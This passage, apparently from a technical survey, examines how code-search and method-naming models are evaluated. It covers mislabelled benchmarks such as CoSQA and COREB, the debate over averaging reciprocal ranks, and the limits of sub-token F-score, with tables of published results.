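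Experts took 34 minutes per pair to write and run tests, so labelling all 412,080 pairs this way would take about 234,000 hours. Even the automatic method checks only 20 candidate snippets per query, a small part of the collection. A correct snippet outside those 20 still counts as wrong, and such snippets probably exist, because 36.7% of the snippets that answer at least one query answer two or more. Gong and colleagues suggest running the labelling program whenever a search engine returns an unlabelled pair, which would be fairer but slow.

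The choice of candidates matters too. In the first version, Gong and colleagues took the snippets that three older code models (CodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5+) rated most similar to the query on average. A snippet that all three models rated low could not become a correct answer. Husain and colleagues had the same problem with CodeSearchNet's human grades.

### What MRR hides and what it doesn't

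Gong and colleagues trained one copy of each model on CoSQA and another on CoSQA+, then tested them on 95 of the real queries from CodeSearchNet, which have about four correct functions each. The two copies of CodeT5+ differed by 0.002 in MRR but by 0.018 in MAP@10, which is MAP computed on the first ten results.

MRR misses most of the difference because the scores are already close to the maximum of 1. In the first version of the experiment, every trained model had an MRR of at least 0.938, so the models nearly always ranked a correct function first, and the remaining differences were further down the list. UniXcoder showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.003 in MRR and 0.027 in a score that counts every correct function. With only 95 queries, though, a gap of 0.018 could be due to chance.

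Gong and colleagues designed the other score, mean multi-choice reciprocal rank, because averaging the reciprocal ranks of all the correct snippets penalises queries that have many of them. Three correct snippets in the top three places would score (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ÷ 3, or 0.61, although no order could be better. Their score subtracts the number of correct snippets above each correct snippet from its rank, so a perfect list scores 1. MAP already gives a perfect list a score of 1, and the current version uses MAP@10 as its main score instead.

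In *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation*, Diaz (2023) similarly argues that reciprocal rank is poor at telling search systems apart in general, and that the problem is worse with good modern systems because so many of them tie at the top. Diaz proposes still emphasizing the first relevant result, but breaking ties with the second, then the third, and so on. This would suit code search if the first correct snippet matters most but the others still have some value.

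These results suggest that choosing a model by its MRR can lead to the wrong choice, but on CoSQA+ itself it didn't. The table gives the scores of all eight methods that Gong and colleagues tested on the current version.

| Method | MRR | MAP | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.175 | 0.164 | 0.232 |
| All-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.172 | 0.162 | 0.227 |
| Jina-embedding-v3 | 0.171 | 0.160 | 0.225 |
| Multilingual-e5-large | 0.166 | 0.156 | 0.218 |
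| All-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 0.163 | 0.153 | 0.214 |
| UniXcoder | 0.140 | 0.132 | 0.187 |
| CodeT5+ | 0.136 | 0.127 | 0.179 |
| Bag of words | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.037 |

All three formulas rank the methods in the same order, even where adjacent scores differ by only 0.001 or 0.002. When a test labels several correct answers, the choice of formula may matter little for ranking models like these. The extra labels also improve MRR, which now gives credit for any correct snippet at the top. In the worked case at the start of this section, the better labels alone would raise the score from 0.25 to 1.

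The labels affected the size of the scores more than the ranking of the search methods. CodeBERT's MRR was 0.392 on the first version of CoSQA+ and 0.175 on the current one, though the candidates changed as well as the labelling method. CodeBERT, UniXcoder, CodeT5+ and bag of words ranked in the same order on both versions.

CodeBERT's first place is surprising because several of the models below it are much newer. Gong and colleagues attribute the result to training, since their copy of CodeBERT had been tuned for code search and the newer models are general-purpose. It may also have helped that CodeBERT was used to choose the candidates, although UniXcoder and CodeT5+ were used the same way and did worse than all the newer models.

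### How many of CoSQA's labels are wrong

The labelled answer in a test can also be wrong. Xue and colleagues state that about 51% of CoSQA's pairs are mismatched "under functional verification" and attribute the estimate to Gong and colleagues. The figure does appear in the work on CoSQA+, but it was already in the 2024 version, when a language model labelled pairs by reading them, so it didn't originally come from running tests.

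It may not be an error rate either. CoSQA deliberately includes pairs that its annotators marked 0 because the function doesn't answer the query. The 2024 version also describes half of CoSQA's queries as having no correct match, which could refer to those pairs. If so, the 0 labels are correct and don't harm the search test, which uses only pairs marked 1.

Xue and colleagues provide better evidence of actual errors. They inspected 80 pairs from the test set and judged 37.5% clearly wrong, 22.5% only loosely related and 40% reasonable. With a sample this small, the share of clear errors in the whole test set could be anywhere from about 27% to 49%, but even 27% is high. For the query "how to make seconds to time in python", the labelled function is `time2seconds`, which does the reverse. For "python making string lower case", the labelled function converts text to camel case, as in `readFile`.

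In such cases MRR gives an engine a higher score for ranking the wrong function first. An engine that puts `time2seconds` first scores 1, while one that puts a correct function first and `time2seconds` tenth scores 0.1. The model that picked the candidates and the people who approved them probably made these errors because the functions' names resemble the query, so the errors may favour search models that rely on names.

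### Failed solutions as wrong answers

Most wrong answers in a search test are easy to reject because they are about something else. A hard negative is a wrong answer that looks right, such as a function that sorts a list in the opposite order from the one requested. COREB, the benchmark that Xue and colleagues released in 2026, takes its hard negatives from programs that failed to solve a given problem.

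The problems come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with tests. Xue and colleagues changed the names and settings in 342 problems but kept the underlying tasks the same, so that models would be less likely to recognise them from training. Two language models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then wrote solutions in five programming languages. Of the 3,414 solutions, 1,065 passed every test.

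In COREB's searches from a description to code, a solution that passed gets a grade of 2, a failed solution to the same problem gets a 1, and everything else has no grade. About 68% of these queries have at least two correct solutions. COREB also tests searches from code to a description and from code in one language to equivalent code in another.

The grades are less informative than they look because the scoring treats a 1 as a 0. A failed solution lowers a model's score exactly as much as an unrelated program in the same place, and only by taking a place that a correct solution could have had. COREB is useful because its collection is full of plausible failures and its tests identify them.

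The table shows some scores from the newer of COREB's two releases. The scores are NDCG for the first ten results, except in the third column, which gives the share of correct solutions that appeared in the top ten.

| Model | Description to code | Description to code (recall) | Code to description | Code to code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 0.434 | 0.749 | 0.813 | 0.698 |
| C2LLM, 7 billion parameters | 0.443 | 0.753 | 0.795 | 0.659 |
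| C2LLM, 0.5 billion | 0.430 | 0.716 | 0.753 | 0.656 |
| Jina code embeddings, 0.5 billion | 0.386 | 0.650 | 0.755 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3 Embedding, 8 billion | 0.328 | 0.521 | 0.660 | 0.320 |

No model led on all three tasks. The small models trained for code beat the much larger general-purpose one, especially at matching code in different languages. The best models found about three quarters of the correct solutions to a described problem but often ranked other programs above them. (The averages for this task also include the short keyword queries on which every model failed.)

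Xue and colleagues measured how often a hard negative ranked above the best correct answer, counting only queries where both reached the top ten. For searches from a description to code, the rate was above 55% for every model, and it was 64% for Gemini Embedding 2, one of the best models overall. The rate was between 43% and 59% for searches from code to code, and between 6% and 30% for searches from code to a description.

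These rates don't show that the models are biased towards faulty code. In the newer release, the description-to-code queries have 3,136 hard negatives and 2,814 correct solutions in total, so a model that couldn't tell the two apart would put a hard negative first about half the time. Some hard negatives also aren't faulty, because when a problem had too few failed solutions, Xue and colleagues added correct ones that broke another condition, such as being in Java when the query specified Python. Most likely, the models can identify which problem a program addresses but can barely tell whether it works.

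That is a reasonable limit for an embedding model, which encodes each program before it sees the query. Many search tools therefore add a reranker, a slower model that reads the query together with each top result and then re-sorts the results. Xue and colleagues tried four existing rerankers on the top 128 results from the larger C2LLM. All four made code-to-description search worse, by 3.2% to 22.4%, and none improved description-to-code search. One improved code-to-code search by 3.3%.

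The COREB paper's own reranker improved results on all three tasks. Its training data included COREB's older release, which has different problems but the same format and code in the style of the same two models, so the gain may be smaller on ordinary software. Contest problems also suit this kind of test unusually well because they come with precise descriptions and many test cases, which few functions in a company's code have.

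### Correct code, buggy code and unsafe code

A snippet can do what the query asks and still be a bad result. The volunteers who graded CodeSearchNet's results complained about slow and insecure code, but their grades mixed quality with relevance. *CoQuIR* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) measured quality separately by giving search models good and bad versions of the same code.

The pairs come from seven existing data sets. Some pair a bug with its fix, and others pair slow code with fast code, insecure code with secure code, or an outdated library call with its replacement. In one example, the query is for a function that creates a pair of encryption keys. The two versions are nearly identical, but one makes 2,048-bit keys by default and the other makes 1,024-bit keys, which are too short to be safe.

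Geng and colleagues introduced two scores for this. Pairwise preference accuracy (PPA) is the share of good-bad pairs in which the model scores the good version higher. Random guessing would get about 50%. The margin-based ranking score (MRS) subtracts the bad version's reciprocal rank from the good one's and averages the differences, so it runs from about −1 to 1, with 0 for no preference.

The two scores can disagree. If the insecure function ranks first and the secure one second, PPA is 0 and MRS is 0.5 − 1, or −0.5. If they rank 40th and 41st, PPA is still 0, but MRS is about −0.0006, because hardly anyone would see either function. PPA shows whether a model can tell the versions apart, and MRS shows whether a user would notice. An MRS near 0 is hard to interpret by itself, since the model may have no preference or may have failed to find either version.

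The table compares ordinary search quality with PPA, both in percent, for four of the 23 models. The bugs are from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects.

| Model | Bugs: NDCG | Bugs: PPA | Security: NDCG | Security: PPA | Outdated calls: NDCG | Outdated calls: PPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 65.0 | 64.9 | 51.0 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 17.7 |
| OpenAI Emb-3-large | 82.1 | 62.6 | 77.5 | 47.6 | 69.6 | 53.4 |
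| RepLLaMA, 8 billion | 82.4 | 65.5 | 79.3 | 50.9 | 73.3 | 54.2 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 84.5 | 68.2 | 81.9 | 57.5 | 75.3 | 57.3 |

OpenAI's model is far better than keyword search at finding relevant code but no better at ranking the secure version first. On these security pairs, which come from the SafeCoder data set, all but one of the 23 models had a PPA between 44% and 58%. Only Voyage-code-3 stayed above 50% on all seven data sets. As with COREB, code quality seems to have little effect in either direction on how most of the models rank results, so they put an insecure function first about half the time.

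The models did somewhat better on bugs, perhaps because the queries share more words with the fixed code than with the buggy code. Geng and colleagues had a language model write each query as a summary of the fixed code. BM25, which only matches words, did as well as OpenAI's model on these pairs.

PPA counts a tie as a failure, and BM25 will often give two versions the same score if they differ only in a word that isn't in the query. The queries were deliberately written without the names of the library calls, so BM25's 17.7% on outdated calls doesn't show that it favors them. Its MRS was −2 on a scale from −100 to 100, close to no preference.

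Some search models accept instructions along with the query, but their PPA was nearly the same whether Geng and colleagues told them to prefer high-quality code, told them to prefer low-quality code or gave them no instruction. Further training on pairs of good and bad code raised the PPA of two versions of RepLLaMA by 20% to 30%, with little effect on NDCG. Language models also wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities when given examples retrieved by the retrained search model.

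### Whether reciprocal ranks can be averaged

Even with better labels, MRR faces an older objection to its arithmetic. In *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided*, information retrieval (IR) specialist Norbert Fuhr (2018) argues that nobody should average reciprocal ranks. He gives an example with three queries. One system has its first correct results at ranks 1, 2 and 4, and another has all three at rank 2. The first system has the higher MRR, 0.58 to 0.50. But its average rank is 2.33, compared with 2 for the second system, so users of the second have fewer results to read on average.

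The objection is that reciprocal rank isn't an interval scale. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts, which is what makes an average meaningful. Moving the correct answer from first place to second lowers the reciprocal rank by 0.5, and so does moving it from second place off the list entirely. An average counts both losses equally, although one user has read an extra snippet and the other has found nothing.

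Tetsuya Sakai replied to Fuhr in 2020, and Moffat (2023) agrees with Sakai. As Moffat summarizes their position, researchers may give a list of results any score that plausibly reflects how people use the list. If users care a great deal about the first result, then a score that drops steeply after it is a sensible measure of what they get, and the average of those scores is a sensible summary. In *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, Moffat (2022) had already argued against discarding reciprocal rank, NDCG and average precision, or adapting them so that their values are evenly spaced.

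Fuhr and his co-authors reject that description of their aims. In *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022), they acknowledge that Fuhr listed averaging reciprocal ranks as a mistake and that Sakai considers it legitimate, but they say their later work is meant to give evaluation better foundations, not to ban particular measures.

Sakai and Moffat have the stronger argument about what is permissible, because a score can directly represent value to the user, as prizes of £100 for first place and £50 for second do. But their condition must still be met, and studies of code search rarely try to meet it. It is hard to believe that a programmer loses as much when the right snippet drops from first to second as when it drops from second to not being found at all. Equal losses are even less plausible for the coding agents that Xue and colleagues mention,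 which search for relevant files before editing a program and can read several results quickly.

Switching to another formula doesn't avoid the dispute. Fuhr also criticises MAP for resting on unrealistic assumptions about users, and the MRS in CoQuIR is an average of differences between reciprocal ranks. It is simpler to also report the share of queries with a correct snippet in first place and the share with one in the top ten. Both sides can accept these figures because they only count queries. In Fuhr's example, the first system has a correct result in first place for one query in three, and the second system for none. Both have a correct result in the top ten for every query.

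## What sub-token F-score counts in a method name

Programmers read the single identifier `findUserInfoByUserIdAndKey` as eight words. If a naming tool suggests `findUserInfo`, it captures the main idea, but an exact-match test scores it zero. Sub-token F-score gives it partial credit. All three suggested words occur in the real name, so precision is 1, recall is 3/8 and the F-score is 0.55. Alon and colleagues used this example to show how their code2vec model handles long, unusual names.

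The measure goes back at least to Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Suggesting Accurate Method and Class Names*. They worked with sub-tokens because they wanted to give partial credit and because programmers keep inventing names. A model that assembles a name word by word can suggest one it never saw in training, unlike a model that chooses among complete names. For a method called `createDefaultShader`, their model suggested `createShaders`, which they considered "usefully close", but its F-score is only 0.4 because "shaders" doesn't match "shader".

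Code2vec went back to choosing complete names, partly for speed. About 13% of the names in its test set never occurred whole in its training data, so it could not match them exactly but could still earn partial credit. *Code2seq* (Alon, Levy and colleagues, 2018) returned to building names from sub-tokens and kept the same measure. It treated `setMaxConnectionsPerServer` as a sequence of five predictions.

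Allamanis and colleagues also raised the main objection to the measure in their 2015 paper. They wrote that a suggestion that differs from the real name "could be equally good, or even an improvement", but replied that matching the names in high-quality projects is still evidence of quality.

### Same words, different meaning

The table shows scores for some suggested names compared with real ones. ROUGE-L, which rewards words in the same order and was used in the sections on comments, is also given here as an F-score.

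| Real name | Suggested name | F-score | ROUGE-L | Meaning of the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `stringToInt` | `intToString` | 1.0 | 0.33 | reversed |
| `countLines` | `linesCount` | 1.0 | 0.5 | same |
| `isEmpty` | `isNotEmpty` | 0.8 | 0.8 | negated |
| `delete_form_data` | `create_form_data` | 0.67 | 0.67 | opposite |
| `deleteFile` | `removeFile` | 0.5 | 0.5 | same |
| `getUserCount` | `countUsers` | 0.4 | 0.4 | same |
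| `deleteFile` | `eraseDocument` | 0 | 0 | much the same |

The three suggestions that say the wrong thing all beat the three at the bottom, which a programmer might well accept.

Researchers deliberately ignored word order. Alon and colleagues count `linesCount` as an exact match for `countLines`, and Wang and colleagues do the same with `diffCompute` and `computeDiff`. Bogomolov, Zhuravlev and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Project-Level Fine-Tuning of ML4SE Models*, explain that changing the order doesn't affect the meaning of such names. That is true of a verb and its object, but not of names built around words like "to", "from" or "before", where the order determines which thing turns into which. Search engines reversed the order on CodeSearchNet, returning `stringToInt` for "convert int to string", so a naming model could plausibly do the same.

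Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) give the pair about form data in *Automating Method Naming with Context-Aware Prompt-Tuning*, along with an example of the opposite error. A model suggested `doBindCurrentConfiguration` for a method called `doSetup`. They consider the two names similar in meaning, but the F-score is 0.33 because the names share only the word "do".

Code2vec represents each method name as a list of numbers, and the lists for many synonyms are close together. The closest names to `size` are `getSize`, `length`, `getCount` and `getLength`. If code2vec suggested these for a method called `size`, `getSize` would score 0.67 and the other three would score 0.

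One wrong word lowers the F-score more in a short name than in a long one. In the 2016 study by Allamanis and colleagues, the model's top suggestion for a method called `right` was `left`, which correctly scores 0. If the programmer had called the method `alignRight`, the equally wrong `alignLeft` would have scored 0.5.

### What each variant repairs

Repeated words can inflate precision if the scorer counts every copy as correct. Bogomolov and colleagues give the example of a model that suggests `getGetGetOrange` for `getApple`. Three of its four words are "get", so its precision would be 75% (they write 80%), compared with 50% for `getOrange`. They therefore delete repeats before scoring, which gives both suggestions 50%, although they expect users to find `getGetGetOrange` much worse. If the scorer clipped counts, as BLEU does, only one "get" would match and the precision of `getGetGetOrange`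 would be 25%.

Deleting repeats also discards words that belong in a name. `copyToFile` would get a perfect score against `copyFileToFile`, because both contain the same three distinct words. With clipped counts it scores 0.86. For `findUserInfo`, the example at the start of this section, deleting the second "user" from the real name raises the score from 0.55 to 0.60.

Exact match catches every error in the table, but it scores `removeFile` no better than nonsense. It can also reverse the ranking that F-score gives. Allamanis and colleagues compared their neural networks with a simple program that finds similar code and returns the name of the method it came from. When only the first suggestion counted, the simple program had the most exact matches (24.3%, against 23.5% for the best network) but a lower F-score (40.0 against 44.7). A copied name tends to be either entirely right or mostly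 wrong, while a network that builds names from words more often gets part of the name right.

ROUGE-L penalises the reversed conversion, but it also halves the score of the harmless `linesCount` and doesn't address negation. Wang and colleagues reported both scores for their model and an older one. Their model led by 8.9 points on F-score (60.2 to 51.3) but by only 4.9 on ROUGE-L (54.7 to 49.8), so the size of its lead depends heavily on whether sub-token order counts.

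With chrF, the character-based metric from the rating studies, `countUsers` gets more credit against `getUserCount` because "user" and "users" partly match. But some opposites also partly match, such as "increment" and "decrement", which share their last seven letters.

Bogomolov and colleagues used F-score and chrF to test whether extra training on one software project improves a model's method names for that project. They compared Code2Seq with CodeTransformer, a much larger model, on 47 projects. The table gives the averages for the smaller projects, which have 20 to 100 test methods.

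| Model | F-score | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| CodeTransformer, trained further on the project | 57.7 | 55.1 |
| Code2Seq, trained further on the project | 44.1 | 37.4 |
| CodeTransformer, no extra training | 38.6 | 37.7 |
| Code2Seq, no extra training | 37.4 | 31.4 |

On the small projects, extra training lets the small model overtake the untuned large one by 5.5 points in F-score, but it stays just behind in chrF. On the larger projects, the two scores ranked all nine versions of the models identically. Bogomolov and colleagues conclude that extra training doesn't close the gap, because the untuned CodeTransformer was significantly better on 25 of the 47 projects and significantly worse on only four. The F-scores for small projects alone would have led to the opposite conclusion.

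Scorers also differ in how they treat the placeholder a model outputs for a word outside its vocabulary. For a method called `getAspectRatio`, the 2016 model suggested "get" followed by a placeholder. Counting the placeholder as a wrong word gives an F-score of 0.4. Bogomolov and colleagues delete it because a user would never see it, and the F-score becomes 0.5.

Even splitting a name into words involves a choice. Some programmers write `doSetup` and others write `doSetUp`. Splitting at capital letters turns the first into "do" and "setup" and the second into "do", "set" and "up", so the F-score between them is only 0.4.

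### Averaging names or pooling words

A test set needs one total, and there are three ways to get it. Researchers can average the F-scores of the names. They can average precision and recall over the names, then combine the two averages. Or they can pool all the sub-tokens and compute precision and recall once, so that long names count for more. Suppose two tools name the same two methods:

| Real name | Tool A | Tool B |
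|---|---|---|
| `isEmpty` | `isEmpty` | `check` |
| `setMaxConnectionsPerServer` | `set` | `setMaxConnectionsPerServer` |

Each tool gets one name exactly right, but their totals depend on the method:

| Total | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the names' F-scores | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| F-score from average precision and recall | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| F-score from pooled sub-tokens | 0.60 | 0.77 |

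Tool A wins under both kinds of averaging, and Tool B wins when the words are pooled.

Published tables give some clues about which method a study used. An average of F-scores can't be higher than the F-score computed from average precision and recall, and it is nearly always lower. In the 2016 study by Allamanis and colleagues, the best network's average precision was 58.9 and its average recall was 40.1. These give an F-score of 47.7, but the study reports 44.7. This suggests they averaged F-scores, first over names and then over their ten projects. They also chose the best of five suggestions by its F-score, which requires a separate score for each name. The three-point gap is larger than the 1.1 points their main improvement to the network added.

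In code2seq, by contrast, every model's F-score matches the value calculated from its precision and recall, apart from rounding. This is consistent with pooling words, as are the code2vec figures discussed in the first section. It is also consistent with averaging precision and recall separately before combining them, so the table doesn't show which calculation code2seq used.

Even when a paper defines its F-score, the published scores may not follow that definition. *Learning to Recommend Method Names with Global Context* (2022), which introduced the GTNM model, defines an F-score for each name and then averages over all names. But GTNM's published precision of 77.01 and recall of 74.15 give an F-score of 75.55, close to the published 75.60. An average of separate F-scores would almost certainly be lower, so the researchers probably calculated a single F-score from the totals for all names.

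### Names that reviewers corrected

Test sets for naming models usually treat the name in the repository as correct. Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How are We Detecting Inconsistent Method Names?*, instead looked for names that someone had checked. When a programmer proposes a change to a shared project, other members review the code and sometimes object to a name. Kim and colleagues searched 144,759 of these proposals from 66 popular Java projects for comments about naming. They kept cases where the name had changed but the code hadn't, then matched names to comments by hand. The result, ReName4J, has 400 methods, each with its old name, its new name and the comment that led to the change.

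They tested three naming tools on the new names. They retrained two of them, Cognac and GTNM, on about 14 million methods, after removing the files that contained the test methods. They had to train the third, Spot, on its original, smaller data set. The table compares the results with those from the tools' own papers, which don't include comparable figures for Spot.

| Tool | Exact matches, earlier test | Exact matches, ReName4J | F-score, earlier test | F-score, ReName4J |
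|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | – | 3.5% | – | 26.3 |
| Cognac | 51.8% | 8.6% | 66.3 | 30.5 |
| GTNM | 62.0% | 14.7% | 75.6 | 44.4 |

Part of the drop comes from longer names. Names in ReName4J average 4.5 sub-tokens, compared with 2.5 in an older test set, which is easier because it has many simple names like `get` and `listen`. GTNM's own test names averaged three. If GTNM guessed each sub-token independently, going from three to 4.5 would lower its exact matches from 62% to about 49%, so length alone doesn't explain a fall to 15%.

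GTNM's earlier test was also easier. The researchers shuffled files from all their projects before dividing them, so one project could be in both the training set and the test set, as in some of the tests of comments. Bogomolov and colleagues show that a project's naming habits matter. In a project called gocd, most test methods have names beginning with "should", but a model trained on other projects began them with "test". Code2vec's F-score was 58.4 on shuffled files but 42.7 in the largest of the code2seq tests, which kept each project's files in only one set. The two tests used different data, so the separation may not explain the whole difference.

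ReName4J isn't a typical sample of names either. It contains only methods whose original names a reviewer thought were wrong, so they are probably harder to name than most. A tool could do badly on them and still be useful for ordinary methods. But programmers need a tool least when the name is obvious, and the common test sets are full of obvious names.

The benchmark also shows how poorly F-score separates good names from bad ones. The table lists eight of the rejected names that Kim and colleagues discuss, treating each as if a tool had suggested it.

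| Rejected name | Reviewed name | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| `getRealmRef` | `realmRef` | 0.80 |
| `testGetConnectionSession` | `assertGetConnectionSession` | 0.75 |
| `createTopicPartition` | `extractTopicPartition` | 0.67 |
| `completeRestoration` | `completeRestorationIfPossible` | 0.67 |
| `transitToRestoreActive` | `enforceRestoreActive` | 0.57 |
| `append` | `appendWithOffset` | 0.50 |
| `register` | `generateToken` | 0 |
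| `size` | `approximateNumEntries` | 0 |

The eight rejected names have an average F-score of 0.49, higher than GTNM's 0.44 on the whole benchmark. Eight examples chosen for a paper may not represent the other 392, but a tool that repeated the rejected name would probably score fairly well. The reviewer objected to `createTopicPartition` because "creating a partition" normally meant something else in that project, but the F-score counts the misleading word as only one wrong sub-token out of three.

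Names that reviewers suggest can get a lower F-score than the names they rejected. One reviewer suggested replacing `completeRestoration` with `maybeCompleteTaskTypeTransition` or `completeTaskTypeConversionIfNecessary`. The programmer settled on `completeRestorationIfPossible`. The reviewer's two suggestions score 0.22 and 0.40 against that final name, while the rejected name scores 0.67.

Kim and colleagues also tested how well the tools warn programmers about bad names. Cognac and GTNM generate a name and raise a warning if its similarity to the existing one falls below a threshold of 0.85. The test mixed the 400 rejected names with 13,137 unchanged names from the same files, so about 3% of the names were bad. Only 2.7% of Cognac's warnings and 2.2% of GTNM's were about bad names, slightly worse than choosing names at random.

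Kim and colleagues suggest relaxing the threshold because it rejects reasonable names. For `createAlterResourceStatement`, GTNM generated `createSimpleResourceStatement`, and the overlap of 0.75 was too low to pass. But if similarity is measured by shared sub-tokens, any threshold low enough to accept that pair would also accept `isNotEmpty` for `isEmpty`, and every threshold would accept `intToString` for `stringToInt` because the two names have the same sub-tokens.

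### Names recovered from compiled programs

Researchers still use the score to test language models. *Reforge* (Koller and Schmidt, 2026) applies it to reverse engineering, where an analyst has only a compiled program and tries to work out what it does. Compiling usually removes the function names. A decompiler can turn the machine instructions back into rough C code, and a language model can then suggest names for the functions. Koller and Schmidt wrote 15 small C programs for the test, so they knew the original names.

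Koller and Schmidt tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced. Each model suggested three names per function, and the researchers scored 4,837 first choices. The models' average F-scores ranged from about 0.18 to 0.29, and their rates of exact matches ranged from 1.9% to 7.1%. More than half of the first choices shared no word with the original name.

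Taking the best of the three suggestions raised the average F-score by 0.06 to 0.12, depending on the model, but this assumes someone can recognise the best one. When Koller and Schmidt automatically picked the suggestion most similar to the identifiers in the decompiled code, the average fell by 0.012. The best-of-five scores in the 2016 study, which rose from 44.7 to 59.6, depend on the same assumption.

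Koller and Schmidt call the F-score a "lower bound on semantic recovery", meaning that a model recovers at least as much of a name's meaning as its score indicates. They tested this by comparing the embeddings of suggested and original names, with randomly paired names as a baseline. Of the suggestions with an F-score of 0, 19.3% were more similar to the original name than 95% of the random pairs were to each other. Chance would account for 5%, so they estimate that about one in seven of these apparent failures had roughly the right meaning. One example was "matrix multiplication", suggested for a function called "mat multiply".

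This is good evidence that the score misses some correct names, although the estimate of one in seven is rough. Embeddings often place opposites close together, so some of the names counted as similar may have been wrong. Some correct names may also have fallen below the cut-off.

Koller and Schmidt searched the suggestions with an F-score of 0 for meaning that the score had missed. What they found isn't evidence that the score is a lower bound, because a lower bound must never be too high. `intToString` has an F-score of 1 against `stringToInt`, the highest possible, although a program that used one in place of the other would fail. To support their claim, they would also need to check high-scoring suggestions for errors.

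The average over thousands of names could still understate what the models recovered, if synonyms are more common than reversals and negations. That is quite likely here because so many scores are 0, but it becomes less certain as models improve and more of their names share most of their words with the original. Part of this would be easy to check, because Koller and Schmidt also record exact matches, which depend on word order. They could list every name with an F-score of 1 that isn't an exact match. That list would contain all the reversed names, along with harmless ones like `linesCount`. Finding the negated names would take more work, because `isNotEmpty` gets the same 0.8 as a name with one harmless extra word.

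## Method names that developers rate above the originals

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before Naming! Enhancing LLM-based Method Name Prediction with Code Summarization*, found that developers rated the original method names below those from each of five language models. Readers in earlier experiments similarly preferred generated comments to the reference comments. A naming tool that reproduced every original name might therefore disappoint the people who read its names, even though its F-score would be perfect.

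The study used 50 Java and 50 Python methods chosen at random from CodeSearchNet, and had each model name every method from its code. The models were GPT-4o mini (labelled GPT-4o in the published tables), DeepSeek-Reasoner, and three small open models with about seven billion parameters each. Newer models have since replaced all five. Six volunteers, each with more than five years of software development experience, then rated the names from 1 (irrelevant or misleading) to 5 (a perfect fit). For each method, they saw the code and, in random order, the original name and the five generated ones.

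| Source of the names | F-score, Java | Rating, Java | F-score, Python | Rating, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original programmer | 100 | 3.53 | 100 | 3.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.59 | 4.37 | 28.04 | 4.13 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51.81 | 4.20 | 43.83 | 4.03 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 44.61 | 4.07 | 31.94 | 3.80 |
| Qwen-Coder | 38.89 | 4.18 | 32.65 | 3.82 |
| Qwen | 38.07 | 3.70 | 34.22 | 3.70 |

DeepSeek-Reasoner had the best F-score in both languages, but the raters preferred GPT-4o mini's names. In Python, GPT-4o mini had the lowest F-score of the five models and the highest rating. It was rated only 0.17 higher than DeepSeek-Reasoner in Java and 0.10 higher in Python, and with 50 methods that difference could be chance. It is more telling that DeepSeek-Reasoner led by 11 to 16 points in F-score and still was not rated higher.

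### The cost of extra words

Precision and recall help explain the disagreement. In Java, GPT-4o mini's recall was close to DeepSeek-Reasoner's (58.2 against 62.6), so its names contained nearly as many of the original words. Its precision was much lower (33.9 against 48.8) because its names included more words that weren't in the originals. For a single name, recall divided by precision equals the suggestion's length divided by the original's, so the averages suggest that GPT-4o mini's Java names were about 1.7 times as long as the originals, and DeepSeek-Reasoner's about 1.3 times.

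F-score penalises every added word. If a model suggested `checkIfListIsEmpty` for `isEmpty`, the suggestion would have a recall of 1 but a precision of only 2/5, for an F-score of 0.57. The name `isNotEmpty`, which means the opposite of the original, would score 0.8.

The raters seem to have minded extra words less than missing ones. Liu and colleagues correlated the ratings with six overlap scores, separately for each of ten combinations of model and language. Recall had a higher Spearman's rho than precision or F-score in all ten. METEOR, which also emphasises recall, similarly correlated better than BLEU with the ratings of comments.

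### How well F-score and the judges follow the ratings

Liu and colleagues also had the same five models grade the names from 1 to 5, using the human raters' instructions. The table shows how closely F-score and the grades from DeepSeek-Reasoner, the best judge overall, correlate with the human ratings, measured by Spearman's rho.

| Names written by | F-score, Java | F-score, Python | DeepSeek judge, Java | DeepSeek judge, Python |
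|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Qwen | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Qwen-Coder | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

For GPT-4o mini's names, F-score had almost no correlation with how much people liked them (rho = 0.02). With only 50 names, that result is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.30, so a weak relationship is possible but a strong one is unlikely. F-score matched people's preferences more closely for Qwen-Coder's names.

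Developers rated GPT-4o mini's names the highest, and those ratings probably varied the least, which makes any correlation harder to find. The judge's correlations are also lowest for these names, but they are still 0.60 and 0.53, so low variation can't fully explain why F-score failed.

The other judges were less reliable. The correlation (rho) between DeepSeek-Coder's scores and developers' ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.53 on model-written names. On Qwen-Coder's Java names it was 0.28, lower than F-score's 0.40. Replacing F-score with a language model therefore helps only if the model is a good judge.

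All these correlations compare names for different methods. Some methods are easy to name, so a judge could score well partly by recognising which ones they are. A programming tool has to choose among several names for one method. Liu and colleagues don't report how well the judges do that, although they collected the ratings needed to find out.

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of what the judges saw. The introduction says that they didn't receive the original names, but the description of the experiment says that they did. The judges graded the originals, so they must have seen them at least as candidates. If the prompt identified one name as the reference, a judge could have used it as a clue to what the method does. The experiment would then be weaker evidence of how judges perform on new code, where no reference exists. But the judges clearly didn't treat the originals as ideal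 answers, since every judge gave them the lowest average in both languages, except that DeepSeek-Reasoner rated Qwen's Java names lower.

### DeepSeek's grades for its own names

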